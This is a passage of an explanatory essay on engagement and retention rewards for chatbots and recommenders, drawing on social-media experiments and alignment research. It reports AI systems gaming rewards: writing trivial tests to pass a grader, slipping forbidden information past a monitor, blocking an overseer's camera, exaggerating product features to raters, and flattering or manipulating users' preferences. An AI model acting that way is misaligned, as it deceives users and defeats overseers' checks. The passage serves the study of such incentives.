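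Meta's developers openly aim to make its chat characters engaging, but the main reward still comes from trained annotators. They rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices guides the reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues also tested five signals from users: continuing the conversation, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. These remained noisy after heavy filtering, and the team ended up using only predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, to help select replies for the model to imitate. The main reward therefore has the same unit and time horizon as an ordinary assistant's, and differs in that annotators are told to judge engagement.

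The kinds of raters have grown faster than the kinds of output they rate. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), preference training still learns mostly from votes on single turns and comparisons of whole replies. Sharma and colleagues write that most preference data captures what people want in the short term. The table compares this typical training loop with Kuaishou's retention reward, leaving out the immediate rewards that Kuaishou adds to it.

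| Property | Assistant trained on preferences | Recommender trained on retention (Kuaishou) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The present reply; the episode ends when it gets its score | Mainly the next 20 or so sessions, with γ = 0.95 between sessions |
| Granularity | One score per reply | One return time per session |
| Rater identity | Paid raters, users who vote, or a model; a reward model usually predicts their judgments | The user's behaviour |
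| Rating standard | Written instructions, such as "more helpful and honest"; for votes, whatever the user has in mind | None; designers assume that a quick return reflects satisfaction |

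## Evidence that people keep using what does not satisfy them

Kuaishou's retention reward would do little harm if people only went back to things they value on reflection. The feared slide can happen only if some behaviours bring people back, or win their approval, without satisfying them. Economists have measured the gap between what people keep using and what satisfies them with some precision for social media, but the evidence for chatbots is newer and more limited.

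### Two selves in one visit

Kleinberg and colleagues model a single visit to an app as a conflict like the one over the bowl of chips. The user sees a series of items, such as videos. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item it stays interested with probability q; if it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, worth W. The impulsive self ignores all of this. An item appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the user moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide whether to leave. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

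A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and yields v − W per item. Then the reflective self wants to leave but has to wait for an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

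The reflective self foresees both phases, and if the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, so each item yields a net gain of 1 as long as the interest lasts.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
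| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more moreish | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

A platform that sees visits lengthen from five items to eight cannot tell whether the user's benefit rose to 8 or fell to 2. If it keeps making the content more moreish, visits keep getting longer until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

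Moreishness can still accompany real improvements, because tempting content is often also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit grows from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, where a visit lasts about six items. It then shrinks to zero at about p = 0.90, where visits are longest at 14.5 items. More engagement helps this user up to a point, but the length of visits does not show where that point is.

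In this model the reflective self decides whether to visit, and the impulsive self controls how long the visit lasts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) divides control in the same way. In one example, someone opens a music app at work to hear calm music. The reflective self picks the first song, the impulsive self determines how long autoplay runs, and the platform profits from long runs. If the impulsive self lingers on the wrong music, the user can steer the algorithm away from that music only by choosing it less often. The same split could apply to starting and continuing a conversation with a therapy chatbot.

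If people work like this, retention is a better reward than time spent or messages sent, because users would return only when their reflective self expects the next visit to be worth more than the alternatives. A return would not show how much more, since in the example users with benefits of 5 and 0.5 both come back. But the value of people's alternatives changes from day to day, so users who benefit more would probably return more often.

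Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the model leaves out a feature of addiction found in models of addictive substances, where past use changes how much a person wants the substance later. If apps have a similar effect, people may return more because of their earlier visits than because of any judgment about the next one.

### Paying people to use social media less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for that effect. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. The self-control problem is close to compulsive use.

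In a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and assigned two treatments at random.

For three weeks, people in the first treatment group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Because the payments were randomly assigned, this is causal evidence that social media use is habit-forming.

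The second treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it on the spot. In this group, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using the limits into the final weeks. People who were already using the apps as much as they wanted would have had no reason to do this. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature. This is better evidence than a survey in which people say they scroll too much, because participants acted to limit their use and were willing to give up money to do so.

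The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which accounts for the 22-minute reduction, and then calculate how much further use would fall as the habit weakened. If the limits removed only part of the problem, the true figure would be higher. The estimate also depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade, so it is less certain than the 22-minute reduction.

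The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the reflective self fully controls whether people return. Participants learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began. Someone who took their own habits into account would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make it easier to earn the money later. Participants accurately predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they knew about the habit. But they cut down in advance by only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. They seem to have understood that today's use leads to tomorrow's, but to have ignored this when they picked up the phone.

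In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that about 42% of participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. In the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of phone use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An average gain in retention could therefore come from satisfied users, compulsive ones or both.

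People can overuse a product and still be better off having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give their users benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion. In the experiment, the payments raised a general index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant.

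Several features of the experiment limit how far it generalises. The participants volunteered, the study began early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits on their use, which probably made those limits more effective. Short-form video has also grown a great deal since 2020. The most important limitation here is that the experiment did not vary how the apps choose content, so although it shows that people overuse social media, it cannot show how much of the overuse comes from training on any particular reward.

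### What engagement ranking selects

To see what a reward adds, researchers need to compare the content an algorithm picks with what people would otherwise have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm then predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes.

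Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Because each user rated both sets, differences between users in taste or in whom they followed cannot explain the result.

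Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological set, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. Twitter's own randomised tests had already found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. The extra time therefore came with content that people valued only slightly more on average, and with political content that they valued less.

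The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to be angrier, but they had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms choose ranking algorithms by testing whether users come back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good. Readers did report feeling happier, by 0.12, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. If Twitter did select its algorithm for retention, it still chose one that made readers angrier.

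This is good evidence about which tweets the algorithm selected. It is weaker evidence about satisfaction over months, since each survey covered a single moment and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Stated preferences are also an imperfect standard. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' own answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. A user may sincerely prefer such a feed without being better informed by it.

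### Content people put up with

Some unsatisfying content makes people leave. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of "tolerance", in which someone clicks on a recommendation, spends time on it and then realises that they didn't want it. A system trained on clicks is rewarded for this behaviour.

The researchers began with two surveys of users of a Chinese website for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. About 59% of respondents said that they feel frustrated or feel their time has been wasted when they spend a long while on a recommendation and then lose interest. About 70% said that they would stop using a platform if this happened consistently. Such answers are weak evidence of what people do, since it is easy to say that one would leave. The researchers therefore looked at logs from the shopping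 site Taobao and from Kuaishou, and found that users with more tolerated items in one week were more likely to become less active in the next. This is only a correlation, and someone already losing interest in an app will probably also watch less of each video.

The causal evidence comes from an A/B test on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. The platform's ranking model had treated every click as a sign of interest. The new versions counted a click either as a sign of disinterest or as a weaker sign of interest if the user watched a smaller share of the video than they usually do. Each experimental group had 80,000 users. Next-day retention rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in another, while watch time fell.

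This is what the two-selves model predicts if the reflective self decides whether to come back. Removing videos that people regret clicking on shortens visits and makes the next one more likely. The result also supports the view that retention reflects satisfaction, at least better than clicks and viewing time do. But Zou and colleagues did not ask the users in the A/B test whether they were more satisfied, and business constraints limited the test to seven days.

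The results are compatible with those from the screen-time experiment because the two sets of results concern different kinds of disappointment. People notice a boring video within seconds, and a feed full of them drives people away, so a reward for return visits penalises such a feed. Participants in the screen-time experiment kept going back to apps they wanted to use less. A reward for return visits is unlikely to penalise whatever drew them back, and may reinforce it.

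### Wanting and liking in conversations with AI

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but in the most severe exceptions, drug addiction and gambling, people want something more and more while enjoying it less. An AI system that made people want to use it more without making them enjoy it more would be a clear case of a hook.

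Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this separation between use and satisfaction in chatbot users. They made Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, more or less inclined to build a relationship by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. At one extreme the model joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in the user as a friend would. At the other it was cold and formal. A steering vector can be applied at different strengths, like a dose, and users can't easily undo its effect through conversation.

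In a four-week study, 2,028 British adults, each randomly assigned to one of five strengths, talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They rated each conversation afterward on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
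| How helpful, whole month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations end, whole month | 6 points higher |
| Feeling understood and connected, whole month | 10 points higher |

Liking fell while attachment grew, but both changes were modest. Engagement ratings of relationship-seeking models dropped by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the colder models rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing gap between the two. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all models, and somewhat faster for relationship-seeking ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

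In many good marriages, excitement also fades as attachment deepens, but Kirk and colleagues reply that in a healthy relationship the feeling of being understood should deepen too. In their trial, that feeling declined by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking models. Participants exposed to these models also expressed a stronger intention to seek out AI companionship, and four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

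A second random assignment produced a similar pattern. Some participants talked about personal and emotional matters and others about British policy debates. The emotional conversations were more likeable and engaging at first, but averaged over the month they were no more engaging, and participants found them less helpful by 4 points. Yet participants in the emotional group relied on the AI more, meaning they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions and acted on its advice, and this gap grew from 7 points to 10. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because people have more personal problems than policy questions to bring to a chatbot.

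The trial assigned participants to models at random, so the differences between the groups are effects of the models. But it can't show compulsive use directly. The researchers told participants to talk to the model every weekday, so their coming back is weak evidence that they wanted to, and the evidence of wanting described here is self-reported.

The findings matter for rewards based on single responses as well as for retention. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and also produced the most attachment, so a reward for how engaging a conversation feels would push a model towards roughly the level of warmth at which attachment is strongest. Ratings from a first conversation would exaggerate the long-term appeal of that warmth nearly threefold, while ratings of helpfulness would give it almost no extra reward.

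Developers may already be moving toward more relationship-seeking models. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama with the steering vector at a little over a quarter of its full positive strength. The cause can't be inferred from the trend alone, and could be preference training, deliberate design or something else.

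### Heavy chatbot users and lonely people

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 2,539 people enrolled and 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could use it for longer if they liked. The researchers randomly gave them text, a neutral voice or a voice with a more engaging personality, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

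The early summary of this trial reported several differences between the groups. For example, among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those assigned to voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. But voice might change how long people use ChatGPT, so holding length of use constant can hide part of voice's effect or create a difference that isn't there. The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

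That null result is evidence against the idea that a more engaging personality quickly makes people dependent. It doesn't rule out a small effect or one confined to a few people, because each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had only about 109 participants. Participants ended the month less lonely and less sociable than they began, but every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it caused either change.

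The trial's more worrying finding is that the top tenth of users by time spent socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. However, nobody assigned them to use ChatGPT heavily. Participants who were lonelier at the start tended to be lonelier at the end and to have more emotional conversations with the model. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots heavily, or something else, such as a bad month, may cause both.

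Phang and colleagues found the same concentration among ordinary ChatGPT users. They used automatic classifiers to look for emotional signals, such as affection or a desire for support, in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. On most measures, more than half of these users rarely or never showed such signals. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time the signals mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group of users. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives caused those increases.

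*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found the opposite relationship in a week-long study of an AI companion. Participants who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness. The result only just reached statistical significance, the analysis was exploratory, and the length of people's messages made no difference. The study is an example of heavy use accompanying a benefit, but like the correlation in the OpenAI trial, it does not show that one caused the other, since people who were getting something out of the conversations would naturally send more messages.

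Other studies found little effect in either direction. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI models but did not benefit from it. A lack of benefit is weaker evidence than harm would be that people keep using what does not satisfy them. Still, if people keep coming back for advice that doesn't help them, their return is not evidence that it does.

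The chatbot studies rely heavily on questionnaires. Answering questions about dependence every week may make people start to notice it, or may lead them to describe ordinary enjoyment as dependence. People also forget how much they use a product. In the screen-time experiment, the control group underestimated its future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had reminded participants of their recent use.

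The screen-time experiment avoided much of this problem by offering people limits and recording whether they used them. A similar experiment with chatbots could offer a randomly chosen group an optional, binding daily limit and record who sets one, at what level and for which kinds of conversation. A student who relies on an assistant to finish a thesis would probably leave the limit off, while someone who asks for the same reassurance every night might pay to have it.

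## Whether a short horizon prevents the slide

Someone who asks an assistant for the same reassurance every night gives its developer two signals: a good rating for tonight's answer and another visit tomorrow. Ordinary preference training uses only the rating. Because it doesn't reward the return visit, this short horizon guards against some behaviors that encourage compulsive use, but not others. A short formula distinguishes the two kinds.

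### The case for scoring only the present reply

Suppose an assistant gives the same kind of reply in every session. Each session earns a rating r, and afterwards the user returns with probability p or leaves for good. The value V of this kind of reply is today's rating plus the discounted value of doing the same again if the user comes back:

V = r + γpV, so V = r/(1 − γp)

With γ at 0, V equals r and the chance of return drops out. Now suppose a hook lowers the rating by c and raises the chance of return from p to p′. It increases V only if

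c/r < γ(p′ − p)/(1 − γp)

At γ = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so no return visit, however certain, is worth any loss of approval. This is the strongest argument for a short horizon, and it doesn't depend on the rater noticing the hook or understanding why it works.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An honest reply answers the question. A cliffhanger holds back the best part of the advice until the next day, which annoys users slightly but brings most of them back. Flattery pleases users immediately and also brings many of them back. The last row shows flattery that users tire of.

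| Reply | Rating r | Chance of return p | V at γ = 0 | V at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.86 |
| Cliffhanger | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4.83 |
| Flattery | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 3.13 |
| Flattery that drives users away | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.45 |

At γ = 0, the cliffhanger ranks last. It overtakes the honest reply once γ passes about 0.33 and ordinary flattery once γ passes about 0.70. At γ = 0.95, return visits count so heavily that an assistant's rating could fall from 0.80 to 0.27 without reducing its total expected reward, if the chance of the user returning rose from 60% to 90%.

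At γ = 0, flattery earns the highest reward whether or not it drives users away, because the reward does not depend on what they do next. A longer horizon corrects this in one case, by ranking honesty above flattery that users tire of, but it ranks the cliffhanger above both.

A short horizon removes the reward for hooks that lower approval now, but not for hooks that please users immediately. How much protection this gives depends on which kind is more common in conversation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the warmth that increased attachment also pleased people from the first session, so a reward for engaging replies would reinforce it even if it counted only the current reply.

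### Experiments that change only the horizon

*MONA* defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get the reward. The cliffhanger fits this definition because withholding advice is rewarded only if the user comes back. Flattery is a single-step hack because it is rewarded immediately.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built three artificial tasks that reward multi-step hacks. They trained systems on these tasks using either ordinary reinforcement learning or a horizon of one step. Both versions got the same reward for each step and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action.

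In the first task, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The short-sighted version earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

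In the second task, the model could slip forbidden information past a monitor in one step and use it in the next. It learned to do so under ordinary training but not under short-sighted training. The third task was a small grid world in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera and scored twice. An agent with a one-step horizon, guided by an overseer's approval of moves that seemed useful for later, pushed in one box, as intended.

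These experiments are unusually clean because the rewards are identical, so a wiser grader can't explain the difference. They support the first half of the argument, that shortening the horizon removes the reward for sacrificing something now to get more later. They can't show how many of the hooks available to an assistant have this structure, because the researchers designed the tasks to have it. *MONA* also states that the method cannot fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply needs only one step.

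Training for a single step helps only if the approval reflects what an overseer expects rather than actual outcomes. To test this, the researchers let a frozen model finish the second task and used its result as the approval for the first step. The hack returned, even though training still covered one step at a time.

A reward model that predicted return visits would reward a cliffhanger immediately, through the rating r, whatever the discount factor γ.

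### How a discount factor of zero can fail

Training can favour behaviour that raises later scores even when each score covers only the present step. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that can raise their scores by changing their own users. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by learning to predict better or by driving away the people who are hard to predict. They call an incentive to change users hidden if the training method does not respond to it, and they ask what might reveal it.

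Their simplest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point, whatever the agent does then. A cliffhanger involves the same trade-off. An agent trained with γ = 0 should never cooperate, and a standard algorithm passed the test.

The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side, compared their rewards at intervals, and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, yet in large populations many came to cooperate. Agents that happened to cooperate had higher rewards by the time the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. A developer who chooses between finished models by usage data adds a similar outer loop.

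A second failure occurred without an outer loop. The researchers ran Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with γ at 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Such an agent mostly repeats its last action, so it mostly sees the reward for cooperating after it has just cooperated, which is 0, and for defecting after it has just defected, which is −0.5. It overestimates the value of cooperating because it tends to cooperate in situations that its earlier cooperation has improved.

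Thumbs-up votes could mislead training in the same way. If weeks of flattery make a user generous with votes, the model's next flattering reply will get credit for goodwill that earlier replies built up. Comparisons avoid this because they hold the user and the prompt fixed, so some of the protection comes from the comparison rather than the short horizon.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic increased users' interest in it, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. Over 20 trials, adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users sooner. The effect appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%; in less accurate ones, the outer loop reduced drift.

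The simulation shows that the mechanism can work in something resembling a recommender. It is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform, because the designers built the drift into the environment. They also tried to prevent the effect by rotating the systems between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the news simulation.

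### Influence that pays at every horizon

Researchers had disagreed for some years about whether short or long horizons are safer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that each side was right about different kinds of influence. They study systems that can change what people want, and they judge each step by the person's current preferences.

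A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If manipulating someone takes ten steps, a system trained with a five-step horizon cannot learn to do it. A longer horizon also makes influence more rewarding. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure, and the system loses 100 points, but he then becomes a believer and each further exposure earns 100. The total reward becomes positive at the third step, so a system with a shorter horizon leaves Bob alone.

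Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a simple class of cases, in which the system can change a person's preferences once and the change is permanent. If the system can then earn a higher average reward than it ever could from the unchanged person, the change is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the reward lost in making the change is finite while the gain at every later step keeps adding up. An assistant that could make its users permanently easier to please would meet this condition.

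Some influence increases reward only when the horizon is short. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so it is the best choice for a system that optimizes only for the next step and a poor one over a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Standard preference training for language models is, on their account, close to a fully short-sighted method. It can still reward undue influence, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out an awkward fact can each sway the rater and raise the rating within a single reply.

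### When looking further ahead helps

The last row of the invented example provides a case for longer horizons. If flattery eventually drives people away, only a reward with a horizon long enough to count their departure will penalise it. Several companies have measured effects of this kind over months or years, though none of these cases involves flattery.

The most careful measurements come from Google's search advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the ads people see today change their willingness to click on ads later. An ordinary A/B test mixes this change with the direct effect of showing different ads, so they showed two groups different ads, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned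 during the first phase.

People learned from the ads they saw, becoming more willing to click after good ads and less willing after bad ones. The accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), traces the effect to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to user satisfaction after a click. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although a short test would have favoured more ads. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for users and for the business.

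Notifications are an even plainer example. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, point out that a system rewarded for opened notifications will, at γ = 0, send every one it can, because only a sent notification can be opened. The harm comes later, when people start to ignore notifications or switch them off. The researchers modelled how a run of opened or ignored notifications changes the chance that a user will open the next one, and trained a new system for Twitter to maximise discounted future opens. In an A/B test, it sent fewer notifications than the existing system, people opened a larger share of them, and engagement with the platform stayed the same.

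LinkedIn engineers Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* that sending a notification whenever it raises the short-term chance of a visit would almost certainly annoy people and reduce their visits in the long run. They replaced a hand-tuned threshold with a system trained to maximise discounted future visits.

Instagram also cut its notifications, but not because of a longer horizon. It measured what a notification caused instead of how likely people were to click on it. Meta (2022) describes an experiment that randomly dropped daily digest notifications half the time to learn which users would have been active without them. Using the results, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

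Two cases from feed ranking show the same pattern as the ads. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected evidence from a workshop of platform staff and academics. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

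In all of these cases, a longer horizon corrected something that users came to dislike, like the boring videos that drive people away from a feed. It is much less clear that users come to dislike flattery.

People sometimes object to flattery. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when an assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. In the formula, the chance of return after flattery may be 0.40 for one user and 0.75 for another, but no published study measures it. A longer horizon would discourage flattery for the first user and encourage it for the second. With enough data on each person, training could teach the model to tell the two kinds of user apart.

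Measuring over a longer period does not correct every effect of rewarding engagement, either. Several platforms have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for long periods, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend less time on the platform and return less often, a difference that lasts for months or years. Yet the Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed valued the algorithm's choices only slightly more than chronological ones. A platform choosing between the two feeds by retention would have kept the algorithm no matter how long it ran the test.

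### Hindsight without the return visit

A reward can take later consequences into account without counting visits. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given after the rater learned how the purchase turned out. They simulated the outcomes because testing bad advice on real people would be slow and hard to justify.

In this setting, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer cannot. The true value is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. A large language model simulated the customers and supplied the ratings used in training.

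When ratings were given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true value fell below zero. The assistant learned to exaggerate, in one case claiming that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction and true value both rose when ratings were given after the simulated outcome.

The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people, who chose products, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

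| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that a rater who sees only the conversation scores the two models almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. This is direct evidence that rewarding only the present reply can favour a model that people later regret trusting. However, the harm here is deception, not compulsive use, and nobody in the study had the chance to come back.

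*MONA* cites this work and warns against the approach. If the reward includes outcomes, a system can learn to produce high-scoring outcomes by means its overseers don't understand, as happened when a frozen model's results supplied the approval. Liang and colleagues partly address this with an outcome simulator that can run without access to what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by making false promises about the product. The assistant can still influence what the customer does.

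The two findings are compatible because they concern different dangers. Hindsight helps when a rater can't yet tell whether a reply was good, but is risky when a system can steer the outcome in ways a rater would miss. Shopping suits hindsight because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. A simulation of how someone will feel a year after being advised to leave a partner would be little more than a guess, and training on it would reward the assistant for matching the simulator's assumptions about relationships.

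### Coming back and being better off

The proposal to lengthen the horizon can thus mean rewarding later visits or rewarding later benefit, and "long-term satisfaction" can refer to either. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in how it collects and uses feedback, but didn't define the term. Measuring satisfaction by asking people months later whether the assistant had been good for them would discourage flattery, while using continued activity as a proxy would add a retention reward to a product that had relied on ratings.

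Even a user's sincere report of satisfaction may not settle whether an assistant has served them well. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant aims at her future satisfaction and learns that soothing her worries about health works better than reminding her of her plan. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. Whether this counts as success depends on whether her earlier or later judgment has authority, and lengthening the horizon only gives more weight to the later one.

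The formula for V shows where visits and benefit come apart. It assigns a value of zero to everything that happens after a user leaves, so someone who leaves because their problem is solved counts the same as someone who leaves in disgust. A reward for benefit would give a good departure some value L of its own. For the honest reply, the formula then becomes

V = r + γ[pV + (1 − p)L]

Suppose everyone who leaves after an honest reply has got what they came for, and people who leave after a cliffhanger have not. With the earlier numbers and γ at 0.95, the honest reply scores higher than the cliffhanger once L, the value placed on solving someone's problem, is above about 3.4. That is roughly the value of four well-rated honest sessions, which seems modest, but L is zero under a retention reward.

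Anderson and colleagues propose the second version in detail. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode that developers train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Success would be judged over a whole course of conversations, by delayed results such as less regret, clearer thinking and progress towards the user's own goals. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through, or a coach that pushes back. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule them.

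They criticize retention as much as ratings for single replies, arguing that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued interaction even when the person would be better off with less. Choosing a mode in advance resembles the daily limits that people set in the screen-time experiment, because it lets people decide on reflection, before they are tempted. But the researchers have only proposed this design, and have not trained a model this way or shown that people would use it.

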